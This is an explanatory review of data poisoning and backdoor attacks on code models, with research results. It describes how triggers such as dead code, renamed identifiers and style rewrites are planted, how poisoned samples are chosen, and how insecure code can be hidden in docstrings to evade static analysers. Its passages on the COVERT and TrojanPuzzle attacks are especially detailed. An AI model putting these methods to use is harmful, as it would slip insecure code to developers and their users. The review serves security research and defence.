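# Data poisoning in code models and its detection

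## What it means to poison a code model

A code model is a machine-learning model trained on source code. An attacker poisons one by planting false or misleading material where the model will take it in, so that it later produces output that suits the attacker. For example, the model may label a function with a security hole "safe", or suggest insecure code to a programmer who made an ordinary request. Research on the problem goes back to at least 2021. Researchers first experimented on small models built for a single task, and have recently also attacked the coding agents that developers use at work.

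Some code models write code. Completion tools continue the line a programmer is typing, chat assistants answer requests, and agents open files, run commands and edit whole projects. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Other models analyse existing code. A flaw detector labels a function as defective or sound, a search model finds code that matches a description, a summariser produces a one-sentence description of a function, and a deobfuscator restores readable code from a program scrambled to hide its purpose. In *Security of Language Models for Code*, a review of 68 papers, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) count summarising as generation because its output is text. Grouped by use, it belongs with analysis, because a summary describes a program and never becomes part of one. The two uses also lead to different harms, since a poisoned model that writes code adds a new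 flaw, while one that analyses code lets an existing flaw through.

### Why names matter to a model

An identifier is the name a programmer gives a variable, function, parameter or class. The computer uses it only to match mentions of the same thing. Renaming every mention consistently doesn't change how the program runs, except in unusual programs that look up their own names as text while running. An edit that leaves a program's behavior unchanged is called a semantics-preserving change.

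Names give a code model a lot of information. People write repetitive, predictable code, and a function with "password" and "hash" in its names usually does something with passwords and hashes, so a model that uses names predicts better in training. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured how much models rely on names. They replaced the names in a set of Python classes, left the structure unchanged and asked several models for summaries. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7, though the exact sizes of these drops are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o also graded the summaries. GPT-4o recognised one program as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but described updates to a grid line by line when they were replaced. More surprisingly, performance also fell on predicting a program's output, a task where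 names should be irrelevant. On contest problems, the share of correct first answers fell from 85.4% to 71.2%.

Missing names deprive a model of a clue, but an attacker wants wrong names, which supply a false one. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models working code whose identifiers came from an unrelated program, and the answers often moved towards the meaning of the borrowed names. The effect was smaller for questions about a variable's type when the surrounding code determined it. They tested older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size in current models. They also cite research in which misleading cues in code gave programmers a false first impression.

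### Where planted material gets in

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast general collection, draws heavily on public repositories. An attacker only needs a repository that the developer's collection script picks up, not access to the developer's systems. Collectors often filter repositories by popularity, but this is a weak filter. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a collector who takes projects with more than 600 stars, and notes that an attacker can add stars with fake accounts. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content.

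Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task with a much smaller dataset, so an attacker can poison a larger share of it with the same effort. A hundred planted samples make up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.001% of one with ten million. The data may come from a public benchmark, a doctored copy of one, or people a company asks to write and rate answers. Chen and colleagues also describe a 2024 attack through the feedback channel of a code generator, which returned users' own snippets to the system.

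The remaining routes do not affect training. A retrieval store is a collection of documents or code that a system searches at each request, adding the best matches to the model's input. Anyone who can write to the store can therefore get text into that input. Agents give attackers more ways to do this, because they clone repositories, install packages and read online documentation during ordinary tasks, and every file they open becomes input.

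For a defender, these routes differ most in how long the damage lasts. A poisoned file in a retrieval store or repository has no further effect once someone deletes it. But if a model has trained on poisoned data, the effect remains in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, even after the data is deleted.

### The terms

A poisoned sample is a piece of data that an attacker has planted or altered so that a model trained on it, or reading it, misbehaves. The target is the output the attacker wants. The trigger is the feature of an input that sets off the planted behaviour, and a backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) puts this in symbols. Let *x* be a program and *y* the correct output for it. Let *T* be the operation that adds the trigger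 and *r* the operation that turns a correct output into the target. The attacker wants a model *f* for which, on most programs,

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*), while *f*(*x*) = *y* still holds as often as before.

A trigger in code must meet conditions that an image trigger, such as a coloured square on a photograph, does not. The altered program has to compile, or the collector's parser will reject it. It has to behave as before, or tests and reviewers will catch it. The trigger also has to be rare in natural code, or clean programs will activate it. Attackers therefore use changes that preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable, adopting a formatting habit, or adding dead code, which never affects the program's result. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sorts the triggers in use into three types: fixed triggers are identical in every sample,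 grammatical triggers vary within a template, and adaptive triggers are fitted to each program. A detector that looks for one repeated string may catch a fixed trigger but is much less likely to catch an adaptive one.

Triggerless poisoning makes a model produce the attacker's target output on ordinary inputs. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, give the example of a programmer building a web page. A clean model suggests the framework's protected way of displaying the page, while a poisoned model suggests a similar-looking call that skips the protection. A backdoored model makes the bad suggestion only when the task comes with a trigger. If no trigger is needed, every programmer who does that task may receive the suggestion, which widens the harm but also means that anyone testing the task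 could find it by chance.

Papers use the term "poisoning" inconsistently. Yan and colleagues use "poisoning attack" for triggerless attacks when they contrast it with backdoors, but elsewhere they use it for both. Chen and colleagues define a poisoned sample as one that contains a trigger, which excludes triggerless poisoning. A claim that a method "detects poisoning" may therefore cover less than its wording suggests.

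Context poisoning means planting misleading material in what a model reads when it is used, without changing its training. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes a case in which someone puts plausible but wrong names in a scrambled program's table of text strings, and the model copies them into the code it reconstructs.

Three ratios recur in the experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the model produces the attacker's target. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. Because poisoned samples are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a million functions include 100 poisoned ones and a detector has a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 9,999 clean functions, so even if it catches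 every poisoned one, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

### Neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an untampered model gets it wrong, by exploiting a weakness the model already had. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must control some of the training data to plant the behaviour, and must also control an input to trigger it.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a comment that tells an agent to run a command. It works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that Vassilev and colleagues compare to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from following instructions in text that has no authority to give them. They do little against a misleading variable name, which contains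 no instruction.

An attacker with access to the model itself can change its weights directly, or retrain it and publish the result. NIST's taxonomy calls both model poisoning. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who runs the training can optimise simultaneously for normal behaviour on clean inputs and the attacker's target behaviour on triggered ones. The buyer of such a model has no training set to screen, so they can only examine the model.

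The same file can fall under different headings according to what happens to it.

| Case | Category |
|---|---|
| A developer trains a model on a public file with planted misleading names | Data poisoning |
| An agent opens that file during a task | Context poisoning |
| A comment in the file tells the agent what to do | Prompt injection |
| A contributor renames a variable in his own code so that an untampered flaw detector passes it | Adversarial example |
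| Someone trains a backdoor into a model and uploads the model | Model poisoning |
| A package contains malicious code of its own | Conventional software supply-chain attack |

The second row is the contestable one. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies files in which only the identifiers have been changed. The files contain no added instructions or vulnerable statements, and the attacker needs no access to the model or its training data. Such a file is an adversarial example under NIST's definition, which covers modified inputs that make a deployed model misbehave. But the attacker does not submit the file to a model, or know which agent will read it or for what task. The attacker leaves it in public and waits, much as someone poisoning a training set does. "Context poisoning" describes this situation better, and it directs defenders to incoming files, which is where they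 should look.

A harder case is a model that behaves as if it had a backdoor although nobody planted one. Chen and colleagues describe work from 2023 that found short instruction sequences capable of misleading ordinarily trained models of binary code (programs in machine-readable form). They list it under model poisoning, but it belongs with adversarial examples because no one had poisoned the models, and a search of the training data would find no poisoned samples. A scanner that flags such a model may still have found a real weakness.

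### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a flaw detector is trained on 10,000 functions, each labeled "flawed" or "safe". An attacker contributed 100 of them. These 100 all have a real flaw but are labeled "safe", and each contains an odd variable name that appears in none of the other 9,900. The poisoning rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%.

During training, the detector adjusts its weights to reproduce the labels. It learns the usual signs of a flaw from the 9,900 clean functions. In the other 100, those signs conflict with the label, while the odd name always matches it. The easiest way to fit all 10,000 is to learn both rules and let the name override the usual signs.

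The owner now tests the detector on 1,000 new, correctly labeled functions, 500 flawed and 500 safe. The comparison is a hypothetical detector trained the same way but without the poison. The last row gives the results for the 500 flawed functions after someone has renamed one variable in each to the odd name.

| | Twin without poison | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on 1,000 ordinary functions | 902 | 900 |
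| Flawed functions passed as safe, out of 500 | 49 | 50 |
| The same 500 with the odd name added, passed as safe | 50 | 480 |

The poisoned detector's accuracy on clean functions is 900 / 1,000, or 90%, against 90.2% for its unpoisoned twin. Chance alone can move such a score by about one percentage point either way, so the gap gives the owner no reason to suspect poisoning. The attack success rate (ASR) is 480 / 500, or 96%.

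*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) calculates ASR using only test items whose true label differs from the target, which here are the 500 flawed functions. If the 500 safe functions were included, the unpoisoned twin would have an "ASR" of about 50% simply for recognising safe code. Even without them, the twin scores 10% because it misses some flaws anyway, so the 96% should be compared with that 10%.

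Ordinary testing misses the fault because ordinary test functions do not contain the name. Holding back part of the original collection as a test set is worse, because that part is poisoned too. If 1% of the collection is poisoned, about ten of 1,000 functions drawn at random contain the name and carry the false label "safe". The detector also labels them "safe", so the owner records ten correct answers. Even if those ten had true labels, the score would fall by at most one percentage point.

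*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that an attack is of little use if it wrecks ordinary accuracy, because the owner would notice. The invented figures are plausible, since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports an ASR of 100% at the same 1% rate, on a small summarising model with no defence.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know comes from experiments in which a team poisons a dataset, trains a model on it, and compares the result with a model trained on clean data. Because the team knows which samples it planted, it can vary their number and show that they caused the change in the model's behavior. These experiments don't show that an outside attacker could get the same samples past a large developer's filters, and the models are often far smaller than commercial ones.

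Experiments with context poisoning need no training, so researchers can run them on products as sold. The results apply directly to current tools but become more dated with each new version. They also depend on how the team decides that a piece of code is insecure. Chang and colleagues rely on two static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it, and an attack counts as failed if both tools miss the flaw.

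Tests of detectors mix known poison with clean code and count how much poison the detector catches and how many false alarms it raises. The results may not hold for attacks the test left out, and an attacker who has read the paper can choose one of those. Studies of developers measure whether people would accept the bad suggestions, which testing a model alone cannot show. Field reports are the only evidence that anyone has poisoned a code model outside a laboratory. These reports are scarce, but that is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a well-made backdoor does not change the model's scores on the usual tests.

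## Training experiments on models that analyse code

Researchers who poison models that analyse code usually start from a public dataset for one task and change the labels of samples that contain the trigger to the attacker's target label. Most of the attacks date from 2020 to 2023. Two newer studies, from December 2025 and October 2026, reuse several of the same datasets and mostly the same small models, so these studies are better evidence about triggers than about current commercial systems.

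### Dead code

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) started with triggers made of dead code. Their two models predicted a function's name from its body, one using the sequence of words and symbols and the other using paths through the syntax tree. They tried fixed triggers and grammatical ones, which vary in wording but share a structure. They expected the grammatical triggers to be harder for a model to learn, but these worked almost as well as the fixed ones, probably because a model can learn the shared structure.

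Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, repeated the test on three larger models with a poisoning rate of 5%. Both kinds of dead code reached an ASR of 100% with every model, on both name prediction and one-sentence summaries. Poisoning barely changed performance on clean inputs. The poisoned models scored between 0.48 points below and 0.37 points above their unpoisoned counterparts on BLEU, which measures how closely a model's text matches a reference text on a 100-point scale.

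Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also describe a dynamic target, which varies with the input because it alters the correct output instead of replacing it. In their example, a poisoned summariser begins an otherwise accurate description with the false claim that the function is thread-safe. A reader who checks the rest of the summary and finds it correct has less reason to doubt the claim.

Compilers may not remove such dead code before training, because they look for it with quick, simple analyses. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that a widely used compiler, even at its highest optimisation setting, kept a branch whose condition contradicted a basic fact of trigonometry. A verification tool for Java also failed to prove that the branch could never run.

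Wan and colleagues used dead code as a trigger in neural code search. Poisoning works differently there because the attacker wants certain queries to return certain code. Yang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds the word "database" to some training queries and pairs them with code that contains both the trigger and a security hole. The model learns to associate the word with that code, so a programmer who later searches with it is more likely to be shown the attacker's snippet.

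In 2022 Li and colleagues widened the range of triggers with CodePoisoner, a tool that produces poisoned samples in four ways. Three follow fixed rules, such as renaming a method or declaring a variable that the program never uses. In the fourth, a language model writes a statement to suit the surrounding code, so that it stands out less. They attacked models for flaw detection, clone detection (deciding whether two functions do the same job) and code repair. These models ranged from older network designs to CodeBERT, a 2020 model with 125 million weights that most later studies also use. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the ASR averaged 98.3%. In one example, a function relies on an obsolete version of an encryption protocol. The poisoned detector flags it as defective, but classifies it as sound once someone adds the trigger. In clone detection, a plagiarist could rename a copied function so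 that the detector classifies it as original.

### Words added to names

A reviewer could notice an extra statement. BadCode, an attack that Sun and colleagues describe in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), instead attaches a short fragment to a name already in the code. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing one variable or function name in this way could lift flawed code into the top 11% of search results, which would be the first 110 in a pool of 1,000 snippets. The rise is large, but the flawed snippet may still be further down the list than most programmers look.

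Ye and colleagues also tested the added fragment on tasks other than code search. They fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect flaws with 1% of the data poisoned and got an ASR of 99.7%, while accuracy on clean functions was 63.1%, compared with 63.6% without poisoning. For clone detection, the same trigger at the same rate reached 99.7% in their main comparison, but only 3.9% in another experiment where the same model was trained for only three epochs. Training length may explain much of that gap, in which case ASR depends on the training setup as well as the trigger.

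### Names chosen for each program

A fixed fragment still repeats in every poisoned sample. Yang and colleagues removed this repetition with AFRAIDOOR, an attack that replaces the local names in each program. The attacker trains a small stand-in model on clean data, then chooses new names that push the stand-in towards the target. The names vary between samples because the best choice depends on the rest of the program.

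The experiments used CodeBERT and two similar models, PLBART and CodeT5, fine-tuned on 300,000 public Python functions, of which 15,000 were poisoned. For summaries, the attack aimed to produce an eleven-word sentence assuring the reader that the function safely loads training data. The models produced it for between 93.8% and 98.5% of triggered functions, depending on the model. For name prediction, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 97.0% and 98.2%. The largest loss on clean data was 0.71 BLEU points, for a CodeBERT summariser that scored 17.50 when trained without poison. That is about 4% of a low score, and the model's owner would need an unpoisoned version to measure the loss.

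It is less obvious what the model learns here than with dead code, because no single word marks the poisoned samples. But the attacker chose all the names to push towards one target, and Yang and colleagues argue that the names therefore share features. These features carried over from the stand-in, a much simpler network, to all three victims. Consistent with this, functions on which the attack failed averaged about 50 tokens (the small units into which a model divides text), against 77 for those on which it succeeded. A short function has fewer names to change, so it can hold less of the signal.

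The summary results are also easier to interpret than the name results. An unpoisoned model would almost never write that exact eleven-word sentence, so nearly all of the ASR must come from the poison. The target for name prediction, "Load data", is an ordinary function name that an unpoisoned model might sometimes predict, and the published rate does not subtract those cases.

### Rewritten code

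Renaming every variable in the training data to a standard form can defeat many name-based triggers, so Ye and colleagues looked for triggers in programming style. They replace a common construct with a rarer equivalent, such as a different form of loop. The rewriting tool adds no dead code, and the result can pass for one programmer's habit. They compared these rewrites with the three older kinds of trigger on the same model, CodeBERT. In the table, F1 combines a detector's misses and false alarms into one score, and all figures are percentages.

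| Trigger | Flaw detection: clean accuracy (1% poison) | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% | Clone detection: clean F1 (1% poison) | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | – | – | 93.2 | – | – |
| Fixed dead code | 64.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fragment added to names | 63.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Names chosen per program | 62.3 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
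| Rewritten style | 63.3 | 70.5 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 98.9 |

In flaw detection at a 1% poisoning rate, fixed dead code had the highest ASR and the rewrites had the lowest. When Ye and colleagues asked people to pick out poisoned code, dead code was also the easiest of the four triggers to spot and the rewrites were the hardest, which suggests that stealthier triggers can succeed less often. The two name triggers do not fit that pattern, since the added fragment was harder to spot than names chosen per program and still worked more often. At 5%, most of the rewrites' shortfall disappears, and on code repair at 1% they did better (97.7%) than names chosen per program (88.2%). Clean scores barely change in the table, but with 10% of the clone data poisoned by per-program names, F1 fell from 93.2% to 88.3%, which an owner could notice.

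Rewrites also worked on StarCoder, a model with three billion weights. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 93% and 98% across four tasks. For summarisers of Java, Go, JavaScript and PHP poisoned at the same rate, the ASR was between 90% and 99%, and BLEU stayed within 0.8 points of the clean models. A model of StarCoder's size is large for this literature but small by commercial standards, and 10% is a very generous assumption about how much of the data an attacker could poison.

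The exact rates need some caution. Ye and colleagues report four different results for one loop rewrite with CodeBERT on flaw detection at 1%: 58.6%, 74.8%, 77.4% and 86.3%. They also don't report how often their unpoisoned flaw detector passes the same rewritten functions. The detector is weak, scoring 63.6% on a dataset where always answering "defective" would score 54.2%. It therefore misses many flaws even without poisoning, and some of the 70.5% in the table is ordinary error. Several weaker rewrites scored only 25% to 30%, which suggests that the ordinary error is well below 70%.

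### Why the shortcut is free

All these attacks depend on the model learning a shortcut from trigger to target. In the earlier worked example, an odd variable name overrode the usual signs of a flaw. If clean functions almost never contain the trigger, the clean data provides almost no examples that would weaken the shortcut during training.

If this account is right, a common trigger should fail. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of a training set and 46% of the clean functions are labelled "safe", as in the flaw dataset above. If one clean function in a thousand contains the trigger, the rule "trigger means safe" is correct for 99% of the training functions that contain it. If 60% of clean functions contain the trigger, the rule is correct for about 50% of them, which is no better than guessing. Ye and colleagues tested this with two naming styles as triggers. The ASR fell as the style became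 more common in the clean data, and at 60% it averaged below half.

The experiments also measured how quickly a model learned the poisoned samples in its first few passes through the data. Across 15 triggers, faster learning correlated with a higher final attack success rate (ASR), at 0.84 for clone detection and 0.79 for flaw detection. The exception was a trigger that was an ordinary coding habit. The clone detector learned its poisoned samples quickly, but the ASR was zero, presumably because the model had fitted those samples using some other feature. Low training error on poisoned samples therefore does not prove that a backdoor exists.

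### Choosing which samples to poison

The attacks above mostly pick the functions to poison at random. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* observes that models learn the shortcut better from some functions than from others. A model may learn little about the trigger from a function that already looks safe, because it can fit the false label "safe" from the rest of the code. If the function looks flawed, only the trigger explains the label.

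To tell the two apart, the attacker compares a triggered function with a neutralised twin. The twin is the same function with the trigger blanked out by placeholders of equal length or, where the trigger is a name, replaced by a harmless name. A scoring model, which the attacker trains briefly on partly poisoned data, gives each version a probability of the target label. The score is the size of the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

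score(*x*) = | log *p*(target | triggered *x*) − log *p*(target | neutralised *x*) |

For example, the scoring model might rate two functions 90% likely to be safe when the trigger is present. With the trigger neutralised, the first function's rating falls to 30% and the second's to 85%, giving scores of about 1.10 and 0.06. The attacker keeps the first function, because its high rating depends largely on the trigger, and drops the second.

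Comparing the triggered function with its neutralised twin works better than comparing it with the original function. Adding the trigger statement shifts every later token, so the triggered and original versions differ in more than the trigger. With fixed dead code at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, choosing by comparison with the twin gave an ASR of 93.5%, random choice gave 89.6%, and choosing by comparison with the original gave 83.7%.

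Comparison with the twin, which was trained without poison, also provides direct evidence that poisoning made the model rely on the trigger as a shortcut. Blanking out a dead-code trigger changed a poisoned model's output 13 to 52 times as much as blanking out a random stretch of the same length. Blanking out the same trigger had 15 to 25 times less effect in the twin than in the poisoned model.

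Selection matters most when the attacker can plant very few samples. The table gives mean ASRs for CodeBERT, in percent. The counts follow from the poisoning rates and training set sizes.

| Task and trigger | Poisoned samples | No poison | Random choice | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw detection, fixed dead code | 21 of 21,854 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| Flaw detection, renamed function | 21 of 21,854 | 63.4 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
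| Clone detection, renamed function | 56 of 80,000 | 8.0 | 22.7 | 77.5 |
| Code repair, renamed function | 93 of 46,680 | about 0 | 50.7 | 87.7 |

Average clean performance stayed within one point of the unpoisoned model in every task. The flaw-detection ASR is 70.7%, but an unpoisoned detector already passes 56.7% of the same functions (the "no poison" column), so the backdoor adds 14 points. In clone detection and code repair, the starting rate is low, so almost the whole ASR comes from the poison.

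Choosing poisoned samples by score modestly reduces the number needed. For the renamed function in clone detection, random choice needed 80 poisoned pairs to reach an average success rate of 80%, close to what scored choice achieved with 56. Reliability improved more, which matters to an attacker who gets only one chance to plant data. With 80 random pairs, the standard deviation between runs was 40 points, so some attempts nearly always worked and others nearly always failed. With 56 scored pairs, it was still 20 points. In one flaw-detection setting, scored choice did clearly worse than random choice (71.9% against 84.3%).

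The attacker does not need an exact copy of the victim model. Using a different kind of scoring model lowered results by at most three points, and in flaw detection the method still beat random choice when the attacker had only a quarter of the victim's training data. The experiment also assumes, less realistically, that the attacker can choose functions from the victim's own training set and replace them with poisoned versions. An outsider who posts files online can add samples but cannot remove the clean copies, so the model would still learn the correct label for nearly the same code.

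### Who writes the labels

These experiments usually differ most from a real attack in assuming that the attacker controls the labels. In a flaw dataset, labels are added to the code separately, so a person who posts a flawed function online cannot mark it "safe" in somebody else's dataset. If the dataset's builders label the function correctly, the trigger appears beside the right answer and the model does not learn the false rule. Clone detection has the same obstacle, because the label describes a pair of functions that the dataset's builder put together. An attacker could avoid this obstacle by publishing a doctored copy of a whole benchmark, as Li and colleagues suggest, but would then have to persuade people to use the copy. Some attacks on image and text models leave every label correct, but the flaw-detection experiments described here do not use them.

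Summarisers are more exposed because an outsider can set the labels. Yang and colleagues built their training pairs from public functions, using the description at the top of each function as the correct summary and the function's own name as the correct name. Whoever posts a function writes both. Code search is similar when its training data pairs functions with their descriptions. The summariser experiments are therefore the most realistic of the group, although 15,000 poisoned functions would be hard to publish unnoticed. The harm is also real, because people use summaries to find defective code, and a poisoned summariser would describe a malicious function as harmless.

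A second gap is that each victim model was fine-tuned for a single task. A developer in 2026 who wants to know whether a function is safe may well ask a general-purpose assistant, which is trained on a very wide range of material. None of these experiments shows whether a shortcut learned from one labelled dataset would survive in such a model. Other researchers have directly measured how many samples it takes to plant a backdoor during large-scale pretraining, which is a separate question.

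Authors who control both their code and its description can also poison their own work. *CoProtector* (2022) proposes this to protect open-source code against people who train on it without permission. Poison can deter them by making the code risky to use, and a backdoor can also serve as a hidden mark. If a model gives a strange answer to a trigger that only the author knows, the author has some evidence that the model trained on the code. Ye and colleagues describe related work by Zhu and colleagues, who used rewritten coding style for copyright protection in much the same way. A collector who screens for poison cannot tell protective samples from hostile ones but has the same reason to delete both, and deleting the protective samples keeps the code out of training, as its author wanted.

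## Training experiments on models that write code

A model that writes code learns to predict each token of a file from the tokens before it. The right answer is always the next token in the file, so training needs no separate labels. An outsider whose posted code is used in training therefore supplies the answers too, which is rarely possible with a flaw-detection dataset.

The training loss for each token is

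−log *p*(next token | preceding tokens),

and lowering it raises the probability of the continuation in the file. Where similar contexts continue in different ways, the model's probabilities move towards the proportions in the data. Suppose programmers choose an encryption setting at 200 places in a collection and always choose a safe one. An attacker then adds 800 places with an unsafe choice. The unsafe setting now follows in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a model that reproduced these proportions would give it a probability of 80%. Those 800 lines could still be a minute share of the collection, because few programs make the choice at all. The overall poisoning rate can look harmless while the rate at the one place that matters is very high.

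### Weak encryption settings

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) presented the first poisoning attack on code completion. It targeted three security settings that programmers already get wrong. The first is ECB, a mode that encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption and reveal a pattern. The second is an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections. The third is using too few rounds of computation to turn a password into a key, which makes the password easier to guess.

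The researchers trained two completion models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor, and the other used the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model with over 100 million weights. Only about 2% of the repositories, or roughly 56, contained code that set an encryption mode. For each setting, the team planted 800 files in which the relevant line ended in the weak choice. For the encryption mode and the protocol version, they added another 800 files that used the same library in other ways, to limit the effect on the model's other suggestions. They then tested the models on 1,500 files that required one of the settings. All figures in the table are percentages.

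| Model and weak setting | Top suggestion, before | Top suggestion, after | Average probability, before | Average probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0 | 100.0 | 7.8 | 88.2 |
| GPT-2, obsolete protocol | 2.2 | 90.5 | 21.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-2, too few rounds | 0.6 | 77.4 | 8.0 | 24.5 |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, obsolete protocol | 0.0 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 36.9 |

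Poisoning raised the share of cases in which ECB appeared among Pythia's top five suggestions from 72.8% to 91.8%, but Pythia never ranked it first. Pythia and GPT-2 both kept their general accuracy. GPT-2's top five suggestions included the programmer's actual choice 92.7% of the time before poisoning and 92.6% to 92.9% of the time afterwards.

However, the model got worse at other uses of the same two libraries. The share of correct first suggestions fell from 41% to 29% for web connections and from 60% to 50% for encryption. These drops barely affect an overall score because the libraries make up so little of ordinary code. Testing security-sensitive libraries separately would be more likely to reveal them.

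Schuster and colleagues also aimed the attack at a single project. They paired the weak setting with text that identifies the victim's files, such as the name of a module that most of those files import, and the safe setting with files that lacked this text. This targeted attack is a backdoor, and the identifying text is its trigger. The general attack is triggerless poisoning, although the paper calls the surrounding code a "trigger".

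Planting files in the training data did not reliably limit the attack to the victim. In the targeted attack on GPT-2, which used 6,000 planted files, the model suggested ECB first in 49.5% of the victim's files but also in 22.0% of other files. When the team instead fine-tuned the trained model directly, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. An attacker with access to the model could therefore target the victim much more precisely, though the model's general accuracy fell slightly, from 92.7% to 91.1%.

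Triggerless poisoning also works on models that turn an English description into code. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) replaced some of the safe snippets in a training set with insecure equivalents and left the descriptions unchanged. Small amounts of poison were enough to make the models generate insecure code. The attack's success depended on the model's design and the poisoning rate, but not noticeably on the type of flaw. Pretrained models still wrote otherwise correct code after poisoning.

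### Hiding the target in comments

Schuster's planted files contain the insecure code openly, so a static analyser can find them. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested a public scanning rule on files poisoned this way with one flaw, and the rule caught every file. But static analysers usually skip comments and docstrings (descriptions written inside Python code), while training data normally includes both. COVERT, the simpler of the paper's two attacks, puts the whole poisoned file inside a docstring. If only the insecure line were hidden there, the model would learn to write that line only in docstrings.

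The attack depends on the model carrying over a habit from descriptive text to working code. To test this, the team fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files. Of these, 160 (0.2%) were poisoned, made up of 16 copies each of ten files. They ran the experiment for four flaws:

- cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which lets an attacker's script run in a visitor's browser;
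- path traversal (CWE-22), which lets a visitor read files outside the intended folder;
- unsafe loading of data (CWE-502), which can let a data file run commands;
- SQL injection (CWE-89), which lets a visitor's input alter a database query.

For each flaw, the researchers took 40 real files that the model had not seen, cut each one off just before the security-relevant line, and asked the model for several continuations. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its first ten continuations contained the attacker's chosen code. On the model with 350 million weights, COVERT succeeded for 41.25% of prompts and plain insertion for 41.88%, so hiding the target barely reduced the success rate. Before fine-tuning, the model already produced flawed code for 12.5% of the path traversal prompts, 2.5% of the SQL prompts and none of the others, or about 4% across the four flaws.

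Counting an attack as successful if one of ten tries produces the flaw is generous, since a programmer usually sees only one or a few suggestions. It is still reasonable if the attacker wants the flaw to reach some programs and does not mind which.

### Leaving a word out

COVERT still places the complete insecure code in the data, so a defender who knows what to look for can search for it in comments as well as code. The second attack, TrojanPuzzle, leaves out the most suspicious word, which often appears elsewhere in the victim's file, for example in an import line. Each planted file uses the same substitute word in both places, and the substitute changes from file to file. The model learns that the two places must match without ever seeing the real word in the insecure code. In a real file, it copies the word from the import line to complete the insecure code.

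This is harder for the model to learn, and the attack succeeded for only 20.42% of prompts within ten suggestions, or 38.54% within fifty. It also works only if the victim's code contains the missing word, which was true of 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting but only 37% for SQL injection. A defender who searches a poisoned dataset for known insecure strings may find nothing. The near-identical copies are a better sign of poisoning, although an attacker can make them less alike.

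When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the number of files but kept the same 160 poisoned ones, COVERT's rate fell only to 34.79% and TrojanPuzzle's stayed at 20.0%. On the original collection, a larger model with 2.7 billion weights gave rates of 34.58% for COVERT and 18.54% for TrojanPuzzle. More training weakened the attacks, which surprised the team because image models tend to fit poison more closely over time. For path traversal, COVERT's rate fell from 77.5% after two passes through the data to 50% after ten, while TrojanPuzzle's fell from 52.5% to 17.5%.

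Success also varied by flaw, and was highest for path traversal and unsafe loading and lowest for cross-site scripting. The team attributes this to the model's having had very few examples of the cross-site scripting target, which occurred seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 and 87 times for the other two. A rare target seems to hinder the attacker because the model has to write it, whereas a rare trigger helped the attacker in the earlier experiments on flaw detectors.

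Competition from safe examples may also play a part. In a part of the collection that held about 246,000 files, the team found the safe call for path traversal in 88 files and the safe call for cross-site scripting in 1,345. At those rates, 80,000 files would contain about 30 safe examples for path traversal and 440 for cross-site scripting, compared with 160 poisoned files for each. Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks still did well on unsafe loading, which would have about 280 safe examples.

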